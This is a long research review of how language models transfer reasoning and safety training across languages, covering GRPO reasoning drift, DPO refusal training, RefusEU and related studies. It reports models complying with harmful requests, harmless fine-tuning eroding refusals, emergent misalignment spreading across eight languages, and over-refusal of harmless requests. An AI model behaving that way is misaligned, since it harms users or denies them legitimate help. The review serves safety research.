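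Some models can either answer directly or first write out extended reasoning steps. Enabling this reasoning helped overall, and it helped more in low-resource languages, which have little text. The gap between high- and low-resource languages was also smaller in larger models. The effect of web text falls from 0.77 for a model of average size to about 0.50 for a model one standard deviation larger.

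Neither model size nor reasoning clearly reduced the disadvantage of languages whose grammar differs most from English. Those languages also tend to need more tokens for the same text, so the equation cannot separate the effects of grammar and tokenisation. Harrasse and colleagues found a similar problem with Arabic tokens.

Misreading the question explains only part of the gap. Enevoldsen and colleagues checked whether each solution contained the right numbers from the question, the right intermediate results and the right final answer. The effect of web text grew from 0.32 at the first stage to 0.45 at the second and 0.77 at the last, so errors accumulated. The last stage also includes failures to follow instructions, because the prompt asked models to put the answer in a marked box, and an answer that the program could not find counted as wrong. Models used the box 94.5% of the time in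 German but only 77.1% in Marathi.

The features account for 92% of the differences between languages on average, but only 23% of the variation in which languages suit which models. Someone could therefore predict that models will generally struggle in Marathi, but not which model will do unusually badly there. This matches Dobler and colleagues' results, in which Swahili training badly damaged some models but not others.

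Enevoldsen and colleagues did not train any models, so their equation shows only associations. For example, the share of English in pretraining seems to matter. The average gap between English and the other languages was 7 points in EuroLLM, whose pretraining text was half English, and 42 points in OLMo 2, whose text was about 90% English. But these models also differ in age and post-training.

### Why written reasoning drifts towards English

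When a model becomes more accurate in Ukrainian, it may have learned to reason in Ukrainian or just to switch to English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes a clear case of switching. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B Instruct on grade-school math problems they had translated into Ukrainian. Its accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, but the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 82.9% to 0.3%. Most of the switch to English happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also rose sharply.

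GRPO can shift a model's reasoning toward English even when the reward doesn't depend on language. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a Ukrainian problem, six in Ukrainian and two in English. Two of the Ukrainian solutions and both of the English ones are correct. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. The average advantage is 1 for the English solutions and −0.33 for the Ukrainian ones. Training therefore makes English more probable, the next group contains more English solutions, and the process repeats.

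The drift did not happen everywhere. The table shows how much of the reasoning was still in the language of the training problems afterwards.

| Training language | OLMo-2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| Japanese | 2.3% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Korean | 14.3% | 82.4% | 94.3% |
| Thai | 1.4% | 84.1% | 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.3% |

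OLMo-2, which was trained mainly on English, switched away from all five languages when reasoning. The other two models mostly kept reasoning in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but Llama switched away from Ukrainian and Qwen switched away from Thai. The amount of text in a language cannot fully explain this, because Llama kept reasoning in Thai and Qwen kept reasoning in Ukrainian. Models could also improve without switching, since Llama gained 16 points in Thai while still reasoning mostly in Thai.

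Harder problems made the drift more likely. After 2,000 training steps on grade-school problems, 94% of the words in Qwen's reasoning were still Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, the figure fell to 14.5%. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 27.1% to 46.7%, although the harder problems presumably contributed to that as well as the switch to English.

Developers can prevent the drift by adding a reward for staying in the language of the question. In the Ukrainian experiment, this kept the reasoning almost entirely in Ukrainian, but accuracy improved less. The trade-off was similar but smaller on Korean general-knowledge questions, where a model that had drifted answered 33.4% correctly and one trained with the language reward answered 31.0% correctly.

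### What it costs to reason in the user's language

People may want to read a model's reasoning in their own language to check it. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy falls when models reason in the user's language. They tested six reasoning models, all from early 2025, in 11 languages. Simply asking a model to reason in a particular language often failed. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 nearly always reasoned in English when asked to use French, and mostly in Chinese when asked to use Japanese.

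The researchers then began the model's reasoning with a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", translated into the language they wanted. The model usually continued in that language. The table shows the same model's averages.

| Test | Reasoned in the requested language: asked → forced | Accuracy: asked → forced |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 46% → 98% | 26% → 17% |
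| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% → 97% | 40% → 33% |
| MGSM (grade-school mathematics) | 94% → 99% | 70% → 72% |

Forcing the model to reason in the right language reduced the number of correct answers by about a third on the competition problems and not at all on the easy ones. But the model already used the right language 94% of the time on the easy problems, so forcing it could change little there. Qi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on as few as 100 solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It then reasoned in the right language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

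Longer training seems to narrow the gap between reasoning in English and reasoning in the language of the question. Dobler and colleagues compared copies of each model trained with a bonus for English reasoning to copies trained with a bonus for reasoning in the question's language. In the languages used for training, the copies that reasoned in English scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The difference was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

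Qi and colleagues used different models and tests, so these figures do not show that training removed most of the loss they had found. Many of the newer tests were puzzles and easy mathematics, where the earlier study had also found little or no loss. The comparison also left out many difficult cases. GRPO can reward Swahili reasoning only if the model sometimes produces it, so Dobler and colleagues excluded languages that a model used in fewer than 2.5% of its initial solutions, which left only Chinese for SmolLM3 and most of the released Qwen3 models.

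Performance dropped much more in some of the cases they did include. Gemma-3-1b-it, a small Google model, got worse at easy mathematics when the researchers trained it to reason in Swahili about Swahili questions. It improved substantially when they trained it on the same questions with a bonus for reasoning in English. According to Dobler and colleagues, *Beyond English-Centric Training* also found losses of up to 10 points in Chinese and German.

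Copies trained to reason in one language used that language for 51% of their solutions to questions in languages they had not trained on, and used the language of the question for 35%. When all the training examples are in Thai, a reward for reasoning in Thai can't be distinguished from a reward for reasoning in the language of the question. Examples in all 11 languages separate the two, and copies trained on them consistently reasoned in the language of the question, even when they had not trained on that language.

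On open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer, reasoning in a language other than English lowers answer quality very little. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, had four models reason in 15 languages but always answer in English. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in languages other than English, its share of distinct answers rose from 28.6% to 36.0% on average, while their quality, as rated by another model, fell only from 96.8 to 95.8 out of 100. Combining answers from all 15 reasoning languages also covered a wider range of values than repeated sampling with English reasoning, which fits the earlier finding that moral verdicts can change with the reasoning language.

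## Does safety training in English carry over to other languages?

To measure how well refusal transfers, researchers can train a model to refuse in one language and count how often it refuses in others. They measure how well reasoning transfers in much the same way.

Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in many low-resource languages than in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and attributes the gap to several causes, including uneven pretraining text and a shortage of preference data written in those languages. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier finding that preference training with a reward model cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

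The safety gap between English and other languages varies widely among newer models, and some do worse in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, gave open models 200 harmful requests in English and versions of them in 59 other languages. Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful replies to less than 1% of requests, both in English and in the other languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful replies to none in English but to an average of 13.7% in the other languages. Llama-3.3-70B gave them more often in English (13.0%) than in the other languages (5.3%). The translations changed some details, so they are not exact equivalents of the English requests.

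### How direct preference optimisation works

Many recent experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In safety training, the preferred reply is usually a refusal and the rejected one gives the harmful help.

The developer first makes a copy of the model that stays fixed. The model in training and the fixed copy each compute the probability of both replies, by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens. The method then calculates a margin:

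m = log(P(r) / P₀(r)) − log(P(h) / P₀(h))

Here r is the refusal, h is the harmful reply, P is a probability under the model in training, and P₀ is the probability under the fixed copy. The margin shows how far training has shifted the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful reply. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−βm)))

β controls how large the margin must be before the loss becomes small. The table uses β = 0.1 and invented changes in probability. Probabilities can realistically change by such large factors because a reply contains many tokens.

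| Stage | Refusal compared with the fixed copy | Harmful reply compared with the fixed copy | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 | 0.69 |
| Early in training | 10 times as likely | A tenth as likely | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| Later | 1,000 times as likely | A millionth as likely | 20.7 | 0.12 |
| Another possible outcome | A tenth as likely | A millionth as likely | 11.5 | 0.27 |

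The formula has no term for language. If every training pair is in English, training changes the model's refusals in Czech only because the model uses some of the same parameters for both languages.

DPO's loss can also fall when the refusal becomes less likely, as long as the harmful reply becomes less likely by a larger factor. DPO therefore does not directly reward well-written refusals. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in Hausa, a West African language, in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples of safe replies in Hausa and then applied DPO. Another model judged the trained model's replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests.

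| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Language quality of refusals (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| Then trained with DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.04 |

DPO reduced mistaken refusals but undid most of the improvement in the model's Hausa. The perfect safety score before training is misleading because the judge marked replies only as safe or unsafe, and the model often failed to engage with the request. A model that can barely write Hausa can't write harmful instructions in it, so a low rate of harmful replies is weak evidence of successful safety training unless the model can also answer ordinary questions in the language.

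### English training compared with training in twelve languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful reply. The requests cover 14 categories, such as violent crime and fraud. The training set has 2,889 pairs per language, and the test set has 1,400 requests per language.

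The researchers started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in which other developers had largely disabled refusals by removing the direction associated with refusing. These models gave harmful replies to more than half of the test requests. Starting with them made it easier to attribute later refusals to the new training instead of the original developer's. The researchers then used DPO to train copies on different sets of languages.

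The table shows the share of harmful requests that received harmful replies. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The others are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which have less text available, but still far more than a language like Yoruba.

| Training languages | 8B, high-resource | 8B, other languages | 70B, high-resource | 70B, other languages |
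|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals disabled) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Safety training in English prevented most harmful replies in every language. In the 70B model, it reduced the rate of harmful replies in the lower-resource languages from 68.7% to 9.1%. Training this model on the other 11 languages also reduced its rate of harmful replies in English, from 81.1% to 2.4%.

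Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety training in English alone is not enough. The 70B results support this conclusion: the English-only copy still gave harmful replies to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5% for the copy trained on all 12 languages. However, the 12-language copy also had 12 times as many training pairs. The researchers did not train a copy on an equally large English set, so some of the 12-language copy's advantage may come from the amount of data, as it did in Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

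In the paper's figures, the mixture of all 12 languages is the best only for the 70B model, though the text describes it as the best for both sizes. The 8B model gave more harmful replies in the lower-resource languages with that mixture than with any other.

The researchers also trained 8B copies on one language at a time. The table shows how often some of these copies gave harmful replies.

| Training language | English | Spanish | Polish | Latvian |
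|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.5% | 79.0% | 53.9% |
| English | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| French | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Spanish | 6.6% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 23.8% |
| Polish | 12.0% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 19.6% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 26.1% | 33.0% | 8.1% |

Safety training in English improved safety in Latvian more than training in Latvian did. Training in Latvian reduced harmful replies in English by only about half. In Dobler and colleagues' puzzle experiments, by contrast, training in the test language always produced the largest gain.

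Krasnodębska and colleagues found that 5.6% of replies in Czech were harmful after training in Polish, compared with 2.6% after training in German and 1.9% after training in French. These results give little support to their suggestion that refusal carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

### Refusing in the wrong language

The 8B copies often stopped replying in the user's language. After English-only training, the model replied in Slovak to 23% of Slovak requests, down from 74% before training, and in German to 45% of German requests, down from 88%. Copies trained on several languages had the same problem. For example, the one trained on all 12 replied in French to only 22% of French requests.

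This switching may explain why English training worked so well in the 8B model. If the model replies to a Slovak request in English, it can use a refusal it learned in English. The table compares six copies, each trained on one high-resource language.

| Training language | Harmful replies to Slovak requests | Replies written in Slovak |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| English | 3.6% | 23.4% |
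| German | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Spanish | 8.4% | 31.2% |
| Portuguese | 23.7% | 70.7% |
| Italian | 25.3% | 78.6% |

The copies that usually replied in Slovak gave harmful replies far more often. This suggests that part of the transfer in the small model came from switching out of the user's language, as part of the improvement in reasoning did in some models. The pattern does not prove that switching caused the refusals, and the copy trained on Latvian does not fit it, since that copy rarely replied in Slovak but gave harmful replies to 18.4% of the requests.

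The 70B model is better evidence that refusal itself carries over. After English-only training, it replied in the language of the request at least 99% of the time for every language, and it still refused most of the harmful requests.

Safety training had little effect on general knowledge. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many languages, none of the four training mixtures lowered either model's average score by more than about 0.3 points. A test of open-ended writing suggests a larger decline. After training on all 12 languages, the 70B model's average rating for correct language in the lower-resource group fell from 4.2 to 3.3 out of 5. Multiple-choice questions would not show this decline because the model can answer them without writing sentences.

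The preferred reply in RefusEU is always a refusal, so training on it could also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure how often their models did this.

### Languages left out of the training

Neuwinger and colleagues tested whether safety training carries over to languages it did not include, and they also counted mistaken refusals. They replaced the harmful details in each training request with harmless ones, producing pairs with similar wording but different purposes. They then trained models on suitable replies in English and 43 other languages, first by fine-tuning on examples and then with DPO. The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies before and after this training.

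| Model | 43 training languages | 16 languages not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

The new languages improved almost as much as the training languages. A few failures, including one in a training language, don't show up in the averages. Olmo's rate of harmful replies in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%.

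Some models also began to refuse more harmless requests. Olmo's rate of mistaken refusals rose from 2.7% to 19.8% on average outside English, and from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili. In English it stayed at about 10%, so an English test would not have revealed the change. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked. Mistaken refusals became rarer in Apertus and rose only slightly in Llama. Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the quality of the general instructions they mixed into the training may be the cause.

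A publicly released model trained on RefusEU gave harmful replies to almost none of 315 requests in each of nine languages other than English, although Italian was the only one of the nine in its training data. The original Llama model gave harmful replies to an average of 3.3% of requests. Refusal may therefore have spread well beyond the 12 European languages, but a model that refused everything would also score close to zero.

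*MPO* (2025) did less well in the same test. This method takes the difference in reward between safe and unsafe replies in the model's dominant language and trains the model to reproduce it in other languages. It outperformed existing methods in the paper's own experiments, but in Neuwinger and colleagues' test, the MPO model averaged 3.9%, slightly worse than the model it started from.

Other developers have tried to avoid collecting safe replies in every language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a model's own behaviour in high-resource languages to train its behaviour in others. The training data included only four of the ten test languages, and the paper reports stable results in the other six, including Swahili and Javanese.

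*CroCo* (2026) studied general preferences instead of refusals. A model wrote 64 replies to each prompt in each language, a reward model scored them, and DPO trained the model on pairs of its own replies. A reward model's scores may not be comparable across languages, but DPO needs only the ranking of replies within one language. The method outperformed fine-tuning on examples, which caused serious forgetting in both models tested. Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments showed a similar advantage for training on a model's own replies.

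For models that reason before they reply, the language of the reasoning in the training examples may matter too. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (Al Sahili, January 2026) reports a small experiment in which safety training on examples with both the request and the written reasoning translated worked better than safety training in English alone, often even on English tests.

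### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune a released model on their own data, for example to improve its Portuguese. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the data contains nothing harmful. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested how this effect depends on language.

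The researchers generated 1,000 ordinary requests and replies in English, checked that none concerned a sensitive subject, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They trained six small models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families on one language at a time, repeating each run with three random starting points. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Including longer runs and other settings, the study covered 357 trained models.

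Each model then received 440 harmful requests in English and in the language it was trained in. The table shows how often the smallest models complied before and after one pass through the harmless data.

| Model | Training language | Complied in English | Complied in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same test |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
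| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same test |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | Same test |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Training a model on the same content in a different language could change how often it complied with harmful requests. Hindi training made Llama comply more often in English but less often in Hindi. Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests after training, but also with fewer harmless ones, so the drop is probably not a safety improvement. Hawkins and colleagues think the model may have deteriorated generally.

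The largest relative increase was in Gemma-3-4B, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training on Portuguese data as it had before. When tested in English, the model barely changed after training on English data and generally refused more after training on other languages. A developer who fine-tuned it on Portuguese and tested it only in English could therefore conclude that it had become safer.

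A general capability test would not reliably reveal the change either. Hawkins and colleagues gave the models TinyMMLU, a short knowledge test, and compared the scores with compliance in English. Compliance rose along with the score in Gemma-3-1B, but it rose while the score fell in Llama-3.2-1B. In several others, compliance generally fell while the score rose or stayed the same. The test measures a model's knowledge, which can stay the same while its willingness to give instructions for a weapon changes. The comparison covered only English, so it does not directly address the fourfold rise in Portuguese.

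Better command of a language may explain part of that rise. Before the training, most of the models complied less in other languages than in English, perhaps because they wrote those languages poorly, as the untrained model did in Hausa. If so, improving a model's Portuguese could help it answer harmful requests as well as harmless ones. This would not explain why Portuguese training also made Gemma-3-1B comply much more often in English.

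To look for an explanation, the researchers computed the direction in each model's hidden states that separates harmful from harmless requests, then measured how far it moved during training. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, yet the English-trained copies often complied at almost the same rate as before. Small shifts accompanied more compliance in the Llama models but more refusal in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models. The size of this internal change therefore does not indicate whether a model has become less safe.

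All six models were small, and the main experiments used strong training settings. With weaker settings, Portuguese training still raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance in Portuguese from 17.7% to 42.5%. Translation errors may have affected some results, especially in Irish, where reviewers judged 17% of the sampled training texts inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in the other languages.

### Emergent misalignment in eight languages

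A model fine-tuned on one kind of harmful example can begin to behave badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to give dangerous medical advice might also start to recommend fraud. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites evidence that separately trained models develop similar directions in their activations associated with this behaviour, and that altering activity along these directions changes how the models behave.

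*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested whether the behaviour also spreads between languages. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual models, on harmful English text. They then tested the models in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

The misalignment appeared in all eight languages, but to different degrees. The languages also seemed to share a direction for misaligned behaviour, and the misalignment was strongest in those whose hidden states overlapped most with this direction.

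If misalignment spreads through a shared direction, the effect should be larger in languages with greater overlap, which matches the results. But the model's proficiency in each language could also explain this pattern, because overlap might be greatest in the languages it knows best, and a model needs some command of a language to express harmful views in it. Removing the direction and repeating the tests in every language would give better evidence. If the direction carries the misalignment, removing it should reduce the behaviour most in the languages with the greatest overlap.

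Emergent misalignment may be less robust than the early results suggested. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Other researchers had reported that a little good training quickly reverses it, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for reply length. Comparisons between languages need similar controls, because the length and style of a model's replies can also vary with language.

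Shared representations can therefore carry both good and bad training into languages that the training data did not include. These representations helped spread refusals to 16 new languages in Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment. In Tiny Aya, harmful English examples affected seven other languages. A developer who wants English safety training to protect Hausa speakers also has to consider that harmful English data may affect those speakers.

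If safety training and harmful training spread between languages through the same connections, both should have less effect on weakly connected languages. The harmless-data experiments offer limited support for this. In Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, compliance tended to rise more, in relative terms, in languages with more text online (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.70). The correlation was not significant in the other four models, and each correlation was based on only nine languages.

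### Locating and repairing the gap

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for where refusal fails inside Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. They used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

The model distinguished harmful from harmless requests in all six languages. At layer 11 of 19, the directions separating the two kinds of request had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The English direction was longer (37, compared with 22 to 25 for the others), so harmful and harmless requests were further apart in English.

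A different change in the hidden states accompanied refusal. This change was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer and grew much larger towards the final layers. A model can therefore represent a Tamil request as harmful in its middle layers and still not refuse it.

The late layers also depended more on language. In Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts in a layer whose use was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of these with each Indian language in layer 11, but at most two in the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this difference may cause the gap, but they did not test whether making the models use the same experts would close it.

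They tried several methods of making the model refuse harmful requests that it had previously answered. The table shows the share of these requests the model then refused and each method's effect on perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Change to the model | Harmful requests now refused | Perplexity compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the harm direction in layer 10 at every step | 65% | Not measured |
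| Halve the output of attention in the last layer | 54% | 1.09 times |
| Double the output of the experts in the last layer | 50% of a very small set, with degraded text | 2.16 times |
| Triple the output of the last layer's shared expert | 0% | 23.7 times |
| Edit a few parts of the last layer's attention | 0–3% | 0.94–1.01 times |

Attention is the part of a layer that draws on earlier tokens. In the last layer of this model, attention made refusal less likely while the experts made it more likely, so weakening attention worked better than strengthening the experts. With attention halved, the model refused only one of 35 harmless requests. Reducing attention to a quarter of its original strength worked less well, recovering 37% of refusals and nearly doubling perplexity.

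Strengthening the harm direction worked only when the researchers added it at every token the model wrote. A single addition faded within about two layers. Repeated additions made the model refuse 4% of the harmless requests. A random direction of the same length made it refuse only about 13% of the harmful ones. The harm direction therefore influences refusal, though it differs from the change that produces the refusal.

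With either of the successful changes, the model still refused fewer than two-thirds of the harmful requests. The tests were small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 65% figure is wide, from 50% to 78%. The perplexity test used English text, so the changes could have worsened the model's Hindi or Tamil more than its English.

A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed a similar gap, complying with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Its experts and attention opposed each other in the late layers, as in the first model. Strengthening the experts raised its refusal rate by 24 percentage points to 59%, but strengthening them further ruined its text. A repair designed for one model may therefore need considerable adjustment for another.

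Other fixes target the parts of a model that several languages share. *Who Transfers Safety?* identified neurons involved in refusal in both high-resource and other languages. Suppressing these neurons weakened safety in many languages, and training only this small group improved it. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) extends the approach from individual neurons to pathways across several layers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) instead calculates changes to a small set of parameters without further training.

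In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a term to the training loss that makes the hidden states for translations of a request point in more similar directions. Developers can add this term to ordinary safety training in one language, without writing safe replies in the others.

Repairs that build on English safety training need some connection inside the model between English and the other language, and that connection is not always strong. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful requests in several low-resource languages were only weakly related to the directions associated with safety in English. Literal translations and culturally adapted versions closely resembled each other, so unfamiliar cultural details cannot be the main reason. The evidence is correlational, and it contrasts with the high similarity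 in Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages. Where the connection is weak, developers may need safety data in the language itself and enough ordinary text for the model to write a clear refusal.

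## If representations are shared, why does behaviour still differ between languages?

Claude uses many of the same internal features for "small" in English, French and Chinese, yet models solve fewer problems and refuse fewer harmful requests in some languages than in others. This may be because training changes only the parts of a model that produce text in one language. The model may also misread the question, or fail to recall a fact it learned in another language. Or it may treat the language as a clue to who is asking and what they believe. These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different things about how values and reasoning generalize across languages.

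### Shared representations without transfer

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, used artificial languages to test whether a shared representation is enough for transfer. Each text recorded the moves in a game of the board game Othello, and each language had its own tokens for those moves. In one kind of language, each move was a single token. In another, a move could take up to three tokens, and in a third, the row and column had separate tokens. Small models learned to predict a legal next move in the same language as the preceding moves. The board was the same in every language, so the researchers always knew what a text meant.

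The researchers trained a probe to read the board from hidden states in one language, then applied it to another. When two single-token languages shared no tokens, the probe got 53% of the squares right. When they shared four, it got 97% right, and the same was true of the other kinds of language. The models also relied on this shared board, because when the researchers used the probe to edit the board in the hidden states, the predicted moves changed to fit the edit, even in a language the probe had not been trained on.

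To test transfer between languages, the researchers first trained models on games that all began with the same three moves, which left the models weak on other openings. They then fine-tuned the models on games with varied openings in one language. The models improved in that language but got worse in the other, although the two languages shared a representation of the board.

Transfer appeared when the researchers trained models to read games in either language but always write the next move in a third, shared set of tokens. Fine-tuning on one single-token language then helped the other just as much. One likely reason is that fine-tuning the earlier models mostly changed how they turned a board into the tokens of one language.

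These models were tiny, and each language had fewer than 180 tokens. In ordinary language models, both reasoning and refusal largely carry over between languages, so the experiment shows only that a shared representation does not guarantee transfer.

Reasoning may seem to generalize across languages better than values do partly because the answers have different formats. The answer to a sum, such as 95, looks the same in most languages, and so does the letter of a multiple-choice option, but a moral explanation in Swahili looks very different from one in English.

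Gaber and colleagues found a similar limit for invented facts. During pretraining, they pushed the hidden states for translated passages closer together, but seeing a fact in the other language was still worth only 2.5% as much as seeing it in the test language. In their models with two copies of English, they forced matching tokens to share some of the numbers that represent them. Sharing a fifth of the numbers raised the figure to only 8.6%, but sharing half raised it to 82.7%.

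In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) studied natural languages using XLM-R, a 270-million-parameter encoder, a model that produces representations of text but does not write replies. They first trained copies of XLM-R to give translations more similar hidden states, using pairs such as German–English and Japanese–Kazakh. They then taught each copy to classify English sentences by topic and tested it in nine other languages. The table shows the results for copies whose first stage of training matched whole sentences.

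| Parts trained on the English task | Accuracy without the first stage | Change due to the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final classifier | 72% | +10 to +15 points |
| The whole model | 88% | −1 to +1 point |

Better alignment helped a great deal when the researchers left the rest of the model unchanged, but hardly at all when they trained the whole model. They attribute this to conflict between training for alignment and training for the task. They compared the directions in which each kind of training pushes the model's parameters, and found that for labelling parts of speech the two were often unrelated or opposed. For classifying sentences, the directions usually agreed, yet accuracy still barely improved when they trained the whole model.

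A simpler explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning already provides most of what alignment offers, since the best aligned copies reached about 87% or 88% either way. The first stage also usually changed the similarity between translations by less than 0.02, partly because some pairs were already near the maximum. The experiment therefore shows that similarity scores predict transfer poorly, but it is a weak test of what a large improvement in alignment would do.

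### Questions that do not reach the shared space

A model may have a shared representation of an idea but fail to activate it when reading some languages. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, tested this by copying hidden states from English into other languages. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions about short passages. It answered 80.3% correctly in English and 69.3% in Italian, and got 148 questions right in English but wrong in Italian.

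For each of these 148, they ran the model on the Italian question and replaced one hidden state, at the second-to-last token, with the state from the English version. When they did this at layer 14 of 32, the model changed to the correct answer in 68.9% of cases.

The English state might have carried only the letter of the right option. To check, the researchers inserted states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. Of the 148 questions, 41.2% changed to the right answer only when the inserted state came from the matching question, so the question's content must have mattered in those cases. Inserting states at early layers had little effect, which suggests the model had not yet assembled the useful information by that point.

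This is good evidence that many Italian failures occur before the late layers, but it does not show that the model misread the Italian. By layer 14, the English state may already contain part of the solution as well as the question, so inserting it could also correct faulty reasoning.

English may not be special here either. The accuracy figures imply that the model got 49 questions right in Italian and wrong in English. The researchers did not test whether Italian states would correct those English failures equally well. If they did, the benefit would come from any successful run rather than from English specifically.

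Other evidence on misreading is mixed. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) cites recent analyses that attribute much of the gap in multilingual reasoning to poor understanding of the input. But on the grade-school problems used by Enevoldsen and colleagues, the model kept making errors after it had extracted the right numbers.

Cheng and colleagues had Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, play noughts and crosses against copies of itself in other languages. It did worst in German, where its losses exceeded its wins by 22% of games. When it still saw the game in German but reasoned in English, its wins exceeded its losses by 20% of games, which closed 89% of the gap with English. Reading was therefore probably not the main difficulty, since a model that could not read the German instructions should not have improved so much. English reasoning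 closed 60% of the gap in another board game, but no reasoning language closed more than half of the gap in a simple form of poker.

### Recalling facts and reasoning without them

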